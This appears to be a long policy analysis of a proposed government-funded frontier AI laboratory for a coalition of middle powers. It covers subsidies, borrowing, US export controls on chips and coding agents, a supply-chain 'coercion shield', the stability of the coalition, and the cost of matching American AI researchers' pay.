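Leicht expects the laboratory to sell first to the coalition's governments and to companies with strict security needs. After that, the governments might have to push private firms to use its models, and they should expect to subsidise it at first. Leicht doesn't estimate the subsidy, but it would be $43–52 billion a year if the laboratory earned what OpenAI did in 2025, about $13 billion.

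A company with the right product can grow its revenue quickly. Anthropic's rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, largely because of its coding agent. But customers can also leave quickly. Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions on Anthropic's models, have been pushing their staff towards in-house alternatives, and daily use of OpenAI's rival coding tool has risen tenfold since early August.

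A new laboratory would also have trouble reaching customers. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. A laboratory founded to escape American control would have to sell through the same three companies or build its own sales network. It would also face cheap competition. In mid-July Chinese companies made the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). A government can protect its laboratory from this competition at home, but not abroad, where the laboratory would need to earn most of its money.

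### Could private lenders carry some of the cost?

Leicht assumes that treasuries would pay most of the bill because private investors in the middle powers couldn't. Anthropic's loans suggest that lenders might cover more of the bill than Leicht expects. Investors put up nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. They did so largely because richer companies backed the deal. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying for them, and Google made a similar promise on the buildings.

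A government could do as Broadcom did and guarantee the laboratory's loans instead of buying the machines itself. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it didn't. On $275 billion, that difference would be worth $7.6 billion a year, though some of it exists because the lenders Broadcom backed are repaid first.

Borrowing would reduce the sum treasuries must provide at the start, but it would not remove the risk. Investors lent to Anthropic because they expected its revenue to grow, while a laboratory with no customers would borrow entirely on its governments' credit. Interest at 5.75% would add almost $16 billion a year, which Leicht's budget does not include.

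### A falling market

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about capital spending, weaker demand and investors' impatience for returns. Chip shares fell most, and the main index of American chip shares lost about a quarter of its value in October and November.

Investors are still funding the leading laboratories, but more selectively. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 18 November in the largest share offering on record. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price the next day, while American indexes were at seven-month lows. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la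 hausse* (2026).

A government thinking of building a laboratory has some reason to wait. If the slump deepens, American companies will cancel orders, and chips, half-finished data centres and experienced staff will all become cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a laboratory in trouble would probably find a buyer, and a coalition with money could be one of the bidders. Waiting would also cost less than Leicht's estimate of $100 billion for every six months, which assumes that the leaders keep expanding. And a coalition that ordered three million chips this winter, just before a crash, could end up with hardware and a laboratory that had lost much of their value.

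But lower share prices have not yet made computing cheap. Renting an accelerator cost about 30% more in May than at the start of the year, Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity in October, and OpenAI blames rising hardware costs for part of its losses. The hourly rent of an accelerator is a better guide for a government than the Nasdaq. A crash would also reduce tax revenue, and treasuries would be even less willing to put up $500 billion just after private investors had lost heavily on AI.

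The slump could instead be a reason to follow Forethought's advice and buy shares in the American laboratories. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all its share options and convertible notes, so the project's whole budget would buy about a third of the company. That stake would bring in the same share of the profits but no say over who may use the models, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share.

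Governments that wait could still start on the parts of the project that take longest. Power and cooling equipment takes years to arrive, but Leicht allows only $10 billion for power stations and grid improvements, or 2% of the total. Most countries could use the extra electricity even if nobody built the laboratory.

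## Could the United States stop the project?

The United States could probably stop the project in its first two years, when the laboratory would still depend on American chips and coding agents. After that, it could still slow the laboratory down, but closing it would be much harder. It could also pressure the coalition's members through tariffs, shared intelligence and military protection. The coalition's main defence would be to threaten to cut off the machines and materials that American chip companies need. The Netherlands is best placed in Europe to make this threat, but its experience gives little reason to rely on it.

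### Chips

Nvidia and a few other American companies design nearly all the accelerators that a frontier laboratory could use, and the Commerce Department already controls their export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that buyers pass chips on to China. Most of the countries likely to join a coalition need no licence. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

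In early March, officials had drafted a much broader rule that would have required American approval for virtually every export of AI accelerators, to allies as well as rivals (Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026)). Small orders would have had a fairly simple review. Once one company owned more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a single country, the host government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI (Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*). To keep three million chips below that threshold, the coalition would have had to spread them over at least 15 countries. The department withdrew the draft a week later (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

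Washington can impose a rule like this within days. The Commerce Department filed the November rule on the 16th, and it came into force on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A letter to Nvidia, like the one Anthropic received in June, would be faster still. But chips already in the laboratory's data centres would keep working, so a ban would hurt gradually. If the laboratory had as much computing power as OpenAI when the ban began, and OpenAI's kept growing fourfold a year, the laboratory would have a quarter of OpenAI's computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two.

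One precaution is to buy chips early, and Brookings recommends that middle powers keep a joint stock of advanced accelerators. Buying early is feasible for a project like Noetra, a Japanese venture building AI for robots, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, but much less feasible for a project that needs three million. Leicht told Reed that there aren't that many chips on the market, and at the recent rate of improvement a chip stored for a year would lose about a third of its value.

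Washington also claims some power over chips after they leave the United States. A foreign data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies now needs American permission, even if it installed the chips earlier (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A European government could ignore a similar order about its own laboratory, because the chips would be on its soil. But it could then expect to receive no more chips, and it might lose repairs and software support for the ones it had.

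Hosting the chips in several countries would help if Washington restricted exports to one member or if one host changed its mind, but not if Washington barred sales to the laboratory by name. The November rule also covers split clusters by counting data centres that pool their work over a network as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Computing rented in the United States would be the most exposed. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht argued in March that the administration could easily cut a foreign laboratory off from American data centres. The Commerce Department had advised that remote computing falls outside its rules, but the November rule appears to make a large exception for AI (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The coalition has little public computing capacity to fall back on. Europe's public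 supercomputers have roughly 57,000 accelerators, about 2% of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

The coalition could design its own chips, but that would take years and would not free it from American rules. Factories that make advanced chips now need a licence to deliver them if the designer lacks American approval. Designers in many allied countries can qualify for approval, but Washington decides who gets it. Washington also still claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

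### Coding agents

Coding agents are the easiest thing for Washington to cut off quickly. In June, a single letter ended everyone's access to Fable the same day. American companies could also restrict access without a government order. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, and expects its competitors might do the same.

Researchers hired from American laboratories are used to coding agents. Leicht told Reed that they would be annoyed and a lot slower without Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A new laboratory could fall further behind because the leaders would keep improving the agents they use internally, while the newcomer would not have even the basic versions.

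Leicht suggests signing a large contract early, before the US government notices that the project might succeed. OpenAI might agree if it wanted to look less hostile to competitors than Anthropic does. The laboratory could also offer to run the agents on its own chips, which would appeal to an American company short of computing power. But that company would have to let a competitor store its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. In November the Commerce Department formally dropped a rule from January 2025 that would have controlled exports of model weights. That removes one obstacle, but the June letter showed that officials can create a new one for a single company overnight.

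The lasting solution is to train a coding agent first and use it to build everything else. Leicht expects the laboratory to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of its first data centres opening. If things go well, the laboratory might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

Until then it could use open-weight models, though Leicht gives this fallback little importance. Even the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is noticeably weaker than the American models, and the security services would want to examine a Chinese model before anyone used it on a project like this. But the laboratory could run it on its own machines, and the US government could not switch it off. Losing American agents would therefore slow the project down, but would not end it as losing American chips at the start would.

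### Tariffs, intelligence and defence

Washington could also punish the members in unrelated fields, which Leicht calls horizontal escalation. Leicht's examples in the interview with Reed are tariffs on unrelated goods, an end to intelligence cooperation, and pressure over Ukraine. Washington could immediately stop sharing intelligence. Tariffs usually take longer, but Brookings points to an existing framework that officials could use for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, an American trade law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds.

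A US threat might be enough to stop the project, because allies nearly always want something else from Washington. On 30 November, EU trade ministers objected to an American bill on chipmaking machines when they met the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. At the time, France was also seeking tariff exemptions for its wine and champagne (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

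American officials might also argue that members had broken an earlier promise. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover projects that do not involve China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

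The laboratory itself can do nothing about this kind of pressure. Leicht thinks no AI policy can solve the problem, and that the members would need to be more powerful in general. For Europe, that means relying less on the United States for defence, which would probably take longer than the four years Leicht allows for the project.

### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against a ban on chip sales. If Washington stopped the sales, the coalition would restrict the supplies that American companies need to make chips. These include raw materials and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. If South Korea and Japan joined, the coalition could also withhold memory chips.

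In return, the coalition would ask only that Nvidia be free to keep selling. Leicht aims the threat at Nvidia as well as the government because Nvidia depends more directly on these supplies and has far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. A shortage would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for continued sales.

One weakness of retaliation is that it could be slow. A chip ban takes effect within days, but if ASML stopped delivering new machines, factories would keep producing with the ones they had and face a shortage only when they needed to expand. Refusing to service existing machines would hurt sooner. Withholding memory would hurt soonest, since every accelerator needs it, but much of the best memory comes from South Korea, and Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join.

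The shield would also hurt the coalition. Its accelerators would come from the same factories, so a shortage would eventually reduce its own supply of chips. ASML would risk losing a large part of its revenue from outside China, which is most of its business. China accounted for 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Nicole Maes, a Dutch lawmaker, has called an American bill that threatens much of that smaller share "disastrous" for the company and the Dutch economy (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)).

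Leicht calls the plan highly risky, partly because it would use up bargaining power that the members could spend on other things. Brookings thinks middle powers should not use their supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. But without such a threat, Leicht expects the project to collapse under American pressure before it gets its chips.

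### The Dutch record

The United States has put pressure on the Netherlands despite ASML's near-monopoly. During President Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Washington could not block the sale directly because the machine had too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the pro-Trump opinion newsletter amuseonx, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

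In 2023 the Dutch government extended its export restrictions to ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The next year, the United States gave the Dutch back the licensing of two other models because they had tightened their own controls as Washington wanted.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would bar toolmakers from supplying or servicing most of these older machines in China. The House version gives allies eight months to adopt equivalent rules before Washington imposes its own, while the Senate version allows 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)).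 Congress may still attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, concludes that ASML has given Europe almost no real leverage and has attracted more American pressure. The reason it gives is "escalation dominance". In a dispute over chips, the United States can raise the stakes in security, finance or trade, where Europe has more to lose.

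The Dutch case doesn't fully test Leicht's shield, though. In these disputes the Dutch were resisting American demands about China, and they have not publicly threatened to cut off American customers. They may also have partly agreed with Washington that selling to China was dangerous. They negotiated alone for most of the period, while Leicht is counting on a bloc.

The dispute over the MATCH Act is a better test of whether a bloc would hold together. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the November meeting, and the French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt companies like ASML. But Germany was partly defending its own firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. Governments will more readily defend existing companies than risk them to protect a new laboratory. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise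 the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. If Congress dropped or weakened it after European objections, a bloc's protection would look more credible.

### Who would join, and who could leave

Of the members Leicht thinks most likely, the EU would bring money and industrial customers, Canada would bring researchers, and both Canada and Australia would be good places for data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea might stay out because they need American protection, but they would bring much of what this group lacks. Britain has experienced researchers and a capable civil service, and Japan and South Korea hold important positions in the chip supply chain.

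Even Australia might not join. In March Leicht warned that some Pacific allies and members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, might be too close to Washington to risk a move that looked adversarial. Australia belongs to both groups. EU support is also less solid than it looks because it depends on many national governments. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and countries near Russia have more reason than France to worry about losing American protection.

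Relations with Washington can also deteriorate quickly, as Canada's have. Leicht thinks another shutdown like June's could change some minds, and would let latecomers join at a higher price. Other countries could pay for access one level below what members get, without full voting rights.

Washington might be able to stop the project by buying off a single member, perhaps Britain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in would cost a member another $20 billion, that it values a successful laboratory at $150 billion, and that Washington offers it a package worth $30 billion to leave. If every other member stays, the project has a 40% chance of success, so staying is worth $40 billion on average after costs and the member should refuse. If another member leaves, the chance falls to 10%, staying loses $5 billion on average, and the member should accept.

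If the others stay, staying is worth $40 billion on average (40% of $150 billion, minus $20 billion), so the member should refuse the offer. If another member leaves, staying is worth minus $5 billion, so the member should accept. The table gives these values in billions of dollars, and its last column shows how confident the member must be that its partners will stay before it refuses.

| Arrangement | Stay, and others stay | Stay, but another leaves | Leave | Confidence needed |
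|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members pay as they go | 40 | −5 | 30 | 78% |
| Members have paid in advance | 60 | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Paid in advance, but US tariffs cost each remaining member 15 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 67% |

It is hard to be 78% confident that a large coalition will hold. If a member has five partners and each has a 95% chance of staying, independently of the rest, the chance that all five stay is 77%. The member would then take the American offer even though it trusted each partner.

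Paying in advance helps because members then save no money by leaving. Leicht proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure access for good at the start, and lose their initial investment if they leave too early. Brookings proposes making access to shared computing and models depend on continued contributions. Members could still work with American companies, but they could not divert shared assets to them or accept deals that undermined the coalition's security.

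These commitments have limits. Tariffs on the remaining members could undo most of the benefit, as the last row shows. The government hosting a data centre could seize it or switch it off despite any agreement it had signed. Up-front payment also makes joining harder, because a government that cannot get its money back will want to be surer of its partners.

### Why Washington might let it go ahead

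The United States might not try to stop the project. Leicht thinks American officials would probably believe their country was far ahead, and would rather tolerate a European project they didn't take seriously than risk their own chip supply. Chips are also less directly dangerous than a model that finds software flaws. Officials would see chip sales to the laboratory as a threat only if they believed it would succeed.

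Recent policy gives this view some support. The administration withdrew its global permit rule in March, and the November rule left most allies alone. When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world. Trump said the same day that selling all but the most advanced chips was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. But the project would need the most advanced chips, which his remark excluded.

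Nvidia would probably welcome the project, since it doesn't want to depend on a handful of buyers. About $190 billion of Leicht's budget would go on computing hardware, if costs divide between hardware and buildings as Epoch AI's estimates suggest. But how hard Nvidia would fight for those sales depends on demand for its chips. When it can sell every chip it makes, a ban costs it very little, because American customers will buy the chips instead. In a slump it would need the coalition's money much more, so the fall in AI shares this autumn might make Nvidia a better ally.

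Nvidia's influence also has limits. The Commerce Department issued the November rule days after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. He returned within two weeks, but by then the scandal had strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it, so Nvidia would need support in more than one department.

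The United States might stop tolerating the project after its first successes, which Leicht expects could make the intelligence agencies worry about the spread of advanced AI. By then the laboratory might have its own coding agent and many of its chips, so a ban would do less damage. The coalition would therefore want to buy as much as it could while Washington was still dismissive. Doing so quietly would be difficult, because governments would have to ask their parliaments for $500 billion and explain in public why they expected the laboratory to succeed.

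## Could a state-funded laboratory match American pay?

A state-funded laboratory could pay most of its staff what American laboratories pay theirs, if ministers freed it from the usual limits on public salaries. Matching American pay for the 3,000 technical staff in Leicht's plan would cost about $10 billion a year. The laboratory could not afford to hire many people who joined Anthropic before its value rose sharply, because some of them would give up tens of millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

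The laboratory would need people from the leading companies because much of what those people know about training frontier models is unpublished. Leicht describes hiring them as a "somewhat legal" kind of industrial espionage, since researchers take their methods with them. The American laboratories constantly hire from each other, so none of them keeps a secret for long. Leicht expects hiring to yield less know-how in future, as the companies separate their teams more strictly and leave more of the work to AI. A government that starts late may therefore get less for the same money.

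### What the American laboratories pay

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish pay scales, but American employers must state a salary when they apply for a visa for a foreign worker, and some of these figures are public. Shibu's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (2026) uses the filings to give the salary range for OpenAI's research scientists, and America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Computer and Information Research Scientists Salary* gives averages for Google and Meta. The filings leave out shares, and Google's cover the whole company, not only Google DeepMind. For Anthropic, InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries* (2026) collects engineers' self-reported pay, which is weaker evidence, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) takes executives' pay from the company's prospectus.

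| Company and role | Salary a year | Shares awarded a year | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research scientist | $245,000–685,000 | Extra | Shibu, February 2026 |
| Google, research scientist | $229,000 on average | Extra | America by Numbers, undated |
| Meta, research scientist | $229,000 on average | Extra | America by Numbers, undated |
| Anthropic, senior software engineer | $320,000 | $250,000 | InterviewPal, April 2026 |
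| Anthropic, lead software engineer | $320,000 | $426,000 | InterviewPal, April 2026 |
| Anthropic, chief executive | $700,000 | $13.3m | Financial Express, for 2025 |

Salaries differ much less than shares do. Anthropic's senior engineers get nearly half the chief executive's salary, but about a fiftieth of the shares.

Shares also make up most of the cost of an average employee. OpenAI awarded its staff an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Its London staff cost more. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the 110 people there, some of them in sales, got an average of £794,000 in salary and about £1.5 million in shares. Including benefits, each cost about $3.1 million. A laboratory therefore can't avoid American pay by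 locating in London, where OpenAI has leased a new office with room for 544 people.

Anthropic's reported average is lower, but it leaves out restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares to staff who stay. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that the company spent about $322,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. Accounting rules kept restricted stock units out of Anthropic's costs until the company listed in November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that it had $23.7 billion of these costs still to record at the end of June, over an average of 2.1 years. Divided among 5,300 employees, that adds roughly $2 million a year each, for a total of about $3.4 million. A state laboratory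 that wants to match the leaders should therefore expect to spend a little over $3 million a year on an average employee.

Meta's offers in 2025 went far beyond these averages. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, cite a reported package of $250 million over four years for one researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports offers of up to $300 million over four years, and says that Meta also compensated recruits for shares they gave up elsewhere. Meta disputed some of the stories, and its spokesperson denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

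These packages are outliers, and they did not stop staff from leaving Meta. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count by People in AI that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The count is second-hand, but it is consistent with Meta's modest results.

### Why shares are harder to replace than salaries

Most staff at these companies receive shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that vest in portions over four years. Anyone who resigns loses the portions that have not yet vested. An employee deciding whether to leave therefore compares the new salary with the old one plus the unvested shares, which may be worth far more by the time they vest than when the company awarded them.

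Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has unvested options that would be expensive to replace. In 2024 Rao received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. About 5 million had still to vest by early December 2026. At November's offer price of $83 a share, Rao, whose salary is $850,000, would lose about $405 million by resigning now.

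Few employees hold that much, but many stand to gain a lot. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone who got options on $1 million of stock in 2024 will have about $66 million on average once they vest. Much of the rise in the share price was recent. In April, selected shareholders, including employees, sold shares back at $25.91 (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026)), less than a third of the price in November.

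Figures from Anthropic's prospectus suggest that its staff would lose about $140 billion if they all left, an average of $26 million for each of the 5,300 employees. At the end of September they had $119 billion of paper gains on options, of which $73 billion had vested, according to The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The unvested $46 billion would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price. They also had 1.03 billion stock units, worth about $85 billion, that they had not yet worked long enough to keep (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026)). The typical employee has much less than that average, because the 940 people who worked there at the end of 2024 hold a disproportionate share.

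People who are only now choosing an employer cost less to recruit. Shares granted to Anthropic's 2024 recruits have multiplied in value by 66. For a new recruit's shares to do the same, the company would have to be worth about $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. Shares in a company that is already so large are more like a salary that can rise or fall, which a government can match in cash.

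The listing also makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures on the day of the listing. Someone who already has $50 million in the bank may not care much about their next salary. A state laboratory ready to hire in the spring of 2027 might find such people easier to approach than at any time since 2024.

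### What a candidate has to weigh

Suppose a researcher is choosing between staying at an American company for four years and joining a state laboratory for the same period. Ignoring tax, and counting a dollar in four years as equal to a dollar today, moving is worthwhile if:

**4c + b + v > 4s + m(u + g)**

Here c is the state laboratory's yearly pay, b is a one-off payment for forfeited shares, and v is the money value the researcher puts on nonfinancial reasons for working there. On the other side, s is the current salary, u is the value of the unvested shares today, and g is the value of new shares the current employer offers. The factor m is the growth the researcher expects in those shares, adjusted for risk. If m is 2, the researcher treats $1 million of shares as worth $2 million in cash.

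Suppose a researcher has a salary of $400,000 and $3 million of unvested shares, and their employer offers another $6 million of shares over four years, the OpenAI average for 2025. The state laboratory pays the researcher $3 million to replace the shares forfeited by leaving, and v is set to zero for now.

| Expected change in the shares (m) | Value of staying four years | Yearly pay the state must offer |
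|---|---|---|
| They halve (0.5) | $6.1m | $0.8m |
| No change (1) | $10.6m | $1.9m |
| They rise by half (1.5) | $15.1m | $3.0m |
| They double (2) | $19.6m | $4.2m |
| They triple (3) | $28.6m | $6.4m |

Leicht's budget allows about $3.3 million a year for ordinary technical staff, which is enough for this researcher unless they expect the shares to rise by more than about 60%. Anthropic's shares more than tripled between April and November, so recent experience would make many candidates refuse the offer. But most people prefer guaranteed money to a gamble with the same average result, which lowers m, as does bad news from the stock market. The same researcher might ask for $4 million a year in a boom and less than $1 million in a slump, so if a government could hire when AI shares were low, it would save far more on staff than it would by bargaining over salaries.

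The state's side of the inequality is also risky. If the researcher thinks the governments may abandon the project after two years, c counts for only two years instead of four. A laboratory that couldn't guarantee its contracts would have to pay nearly twice as much a year to make an equally valuable offer. Leicht proposes guaranteed packages for the founders, but the rest of the staff would have as much reason to want them.

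### Does the $65 billion staff bill add up?

The four items in Leicht's staff budget come to $62.5 billion.

| Group | People | Four-year cost | Implied pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 | $2.5bn | $89m a year |
| Senior researchers | 150 | $10bn | $16.7m a year |
| Technical staff | 3,000 | $40bn | $3.3m a year |
| Forfeited shares | All 3,157 | $10bn | $3.2m, paid once |
| **Total** | **3,157** | **$62.5bn** | |

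The largest item in Leicht's budget is technical staff, at $3.3 million a year per person, because the laboratory would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. This figure is plausible, as it is very close to the average cost of an employee at Anthropic or at OpenAI's London office. Those averages include sales staff and administrators, so good engineers may cost more.

Leicht's $10 billion figure for senior researchers doesn't match the stated pay of $5–8 million a year. At that rate, 150 people would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. The larger sum may still be closer to what is needed, because $5 million a year is only about one and a half times the average cost of an Anthropic employee, and Meta has offered its most prized recruits far more.

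The founders' packages, at about $357 million each, are larger than the reported $250 million package at Meta, but they would matter little to the kind of person Leicht has in mind. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so the offer would increase their wealth by less than 2%. Someone that rich would come for the chance to run the laboratory, and the government might be able to hire them for much less.

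The allowance for forfeited shares is the weakest part of the budget. Leicht proposed the $10 billion in June, five months before Anthropic's listing, and described it as a minimum. It would compensate about 380 Anthropic employees with average holdings of $26 million. If a tenth of the recruits were such employees, they would use up more than $8 billion, leaving less than $2 billion for the other 2,800 people. The laboratory could instead hire people who joined more recently and would forfeit less, or people from companies whose shares have risen less. But some of the most useful people have trained several generations of models, and they joined early.

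The total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Even if the staff cost $80 billion, the project's budget would rise by only 3%. Finding enough people may be a bigger problem than paying them. The laboratory would need 3,157 people, and Anthropic's entire workforce is about 5,300. Coding agents may reduce the number it needs, but they would also make the few people who can direct them well more valuable.

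Governments would recover some of the money through income tax on staff who moved to Europe. At an average rate of 45%, they would collect about $28 billion of the $62.5 billion in pay, and Leicht's budget does not count this revenue. But each country would tax only the staff who lived there, so members without an office would subsidise those with one. The highest earners in California already lose about half of each extra dollar to tax, so tax is less of a deterrent to candidates than many people assume.

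### Limits on public pay

Public employers pay far less than this and have strict pay rules. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs paying from about £65,000 for junior posts to £145,000 for the most senior. More than half of the top figure was an allowance that the government had introduced to attract such staff, added to the normal civil-service salary. An average employee at OpenAI's London office cost 16 times as much as someone in the institute's best-paid grade.

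The American government's research laboratories also pay less than companies. In the visa filings that America by Numbers compiled, computer scientists at the Brookhaven and Oak Ridge national laboratories earned $123,000 and $141,000 on average, compared with $229,000 at Google and Meta. These figures cover only salaries, and the national laboratories have no shares to offer.

Exceeding public pay limits usually requires high-level approval. For years, British Treasury rules required a minister to approve each new public appointment that paid £150,000 or more. Under such a rule, ministers would have to approve nearly every contract at Leicht's laboratory. Since 2012, France has capped the pay of the heads of state-owned companies at €450,000 a year, about a sixth of what Leicht would pay an ordinary engineer. German rules generally forbid organisations that depend on federal grants from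 paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. A parliament can exempt a new body from such rules by law, but it would have to do so before the laboratory could make its first offer.

Coleman and Lawrence want that freedom for a smaller purpose. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, they argue that the British government's new AI taskforce should have its own budget and permission to spend under uncertainty, including on top talent. The government wants to model it on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. That example is only partly helpful, because Kate Bingham, the venture capitalist who led the vaccine taskforce, took no salary and served for about half a year, while a laboratory needs thousands of people for much longer.

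A state laboratory could instead give its staff shares in itself, since Leicht's plan allows governments to sell part of the company later. This would reduce the cash it needs, but candidates would heavily discount the shares for the risk of failure. If a researcher thought the project had a one-in-five chance of success, shares worth $10 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed would be worth at most $2 million to them. The European Future AI Initiative can't offer shares, because its laboratory will be a non-profit company.

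European tax rules also make shares less attractive. Each country taxes employee options differently, and some tax the gain when an employee buys the shares, which may be years before anyone can sell them. An engineer with a paper gain of $1 million and a tax rate of 45% would then owe $450,000 in cash. Britain's most generous scheme covers only companies with assets of up to £120 million, which excludes any well-funded laboratory. In November, 59 European founders and scientists asked the EU to harmonise the treatment of options and provide more money for AI (IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026)). Harmonising the treatment of options would help private companies more than a state laboratory that pays in cash.

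### What might make up for lower pay

The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that people will accept lower pay. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. An average OpenAI employee in London who moved to the top of the institute's pay scale last year would have given up more than £2 million a year. For such people, v in the inequality is very large.

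However, a hundred people is far fewer than 3,000, and the institute offers staff the chance to test models for dangers, which a frontier laboratory would not. Many of them worry about where the technology is going. Anthropic's early employees have similar worries, and some signed a petition in July that urged the American government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development. A laboratory that governments founded to catch up with the leaders might appeal to researchers who want democracies other than the United States to have a say, but it would put off those who think there are already too many competitors.

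American companies also recruit on mission. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that so much money makes it harder to keep people who care about the company's purpose. A state laboratory would avoid that problem because its lower salaries would deter people who came only for the money, but it would still compete with companies that can offer both a mission and much higher pay.

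Computing power might be a stronger attraction, because researchers can test more of their ideas when they have more chips. Leicht's plan would give the laboratory about 950 accelerators per staff member by the end of the four years. The laboratory's total capacity would roughly match what forecasters expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026, with three-fifths as many staff. But researchers who joined in the first year would have little of that capacity at first, and by the time the laboratory opened its own sites, Anthropic would probably have far more.

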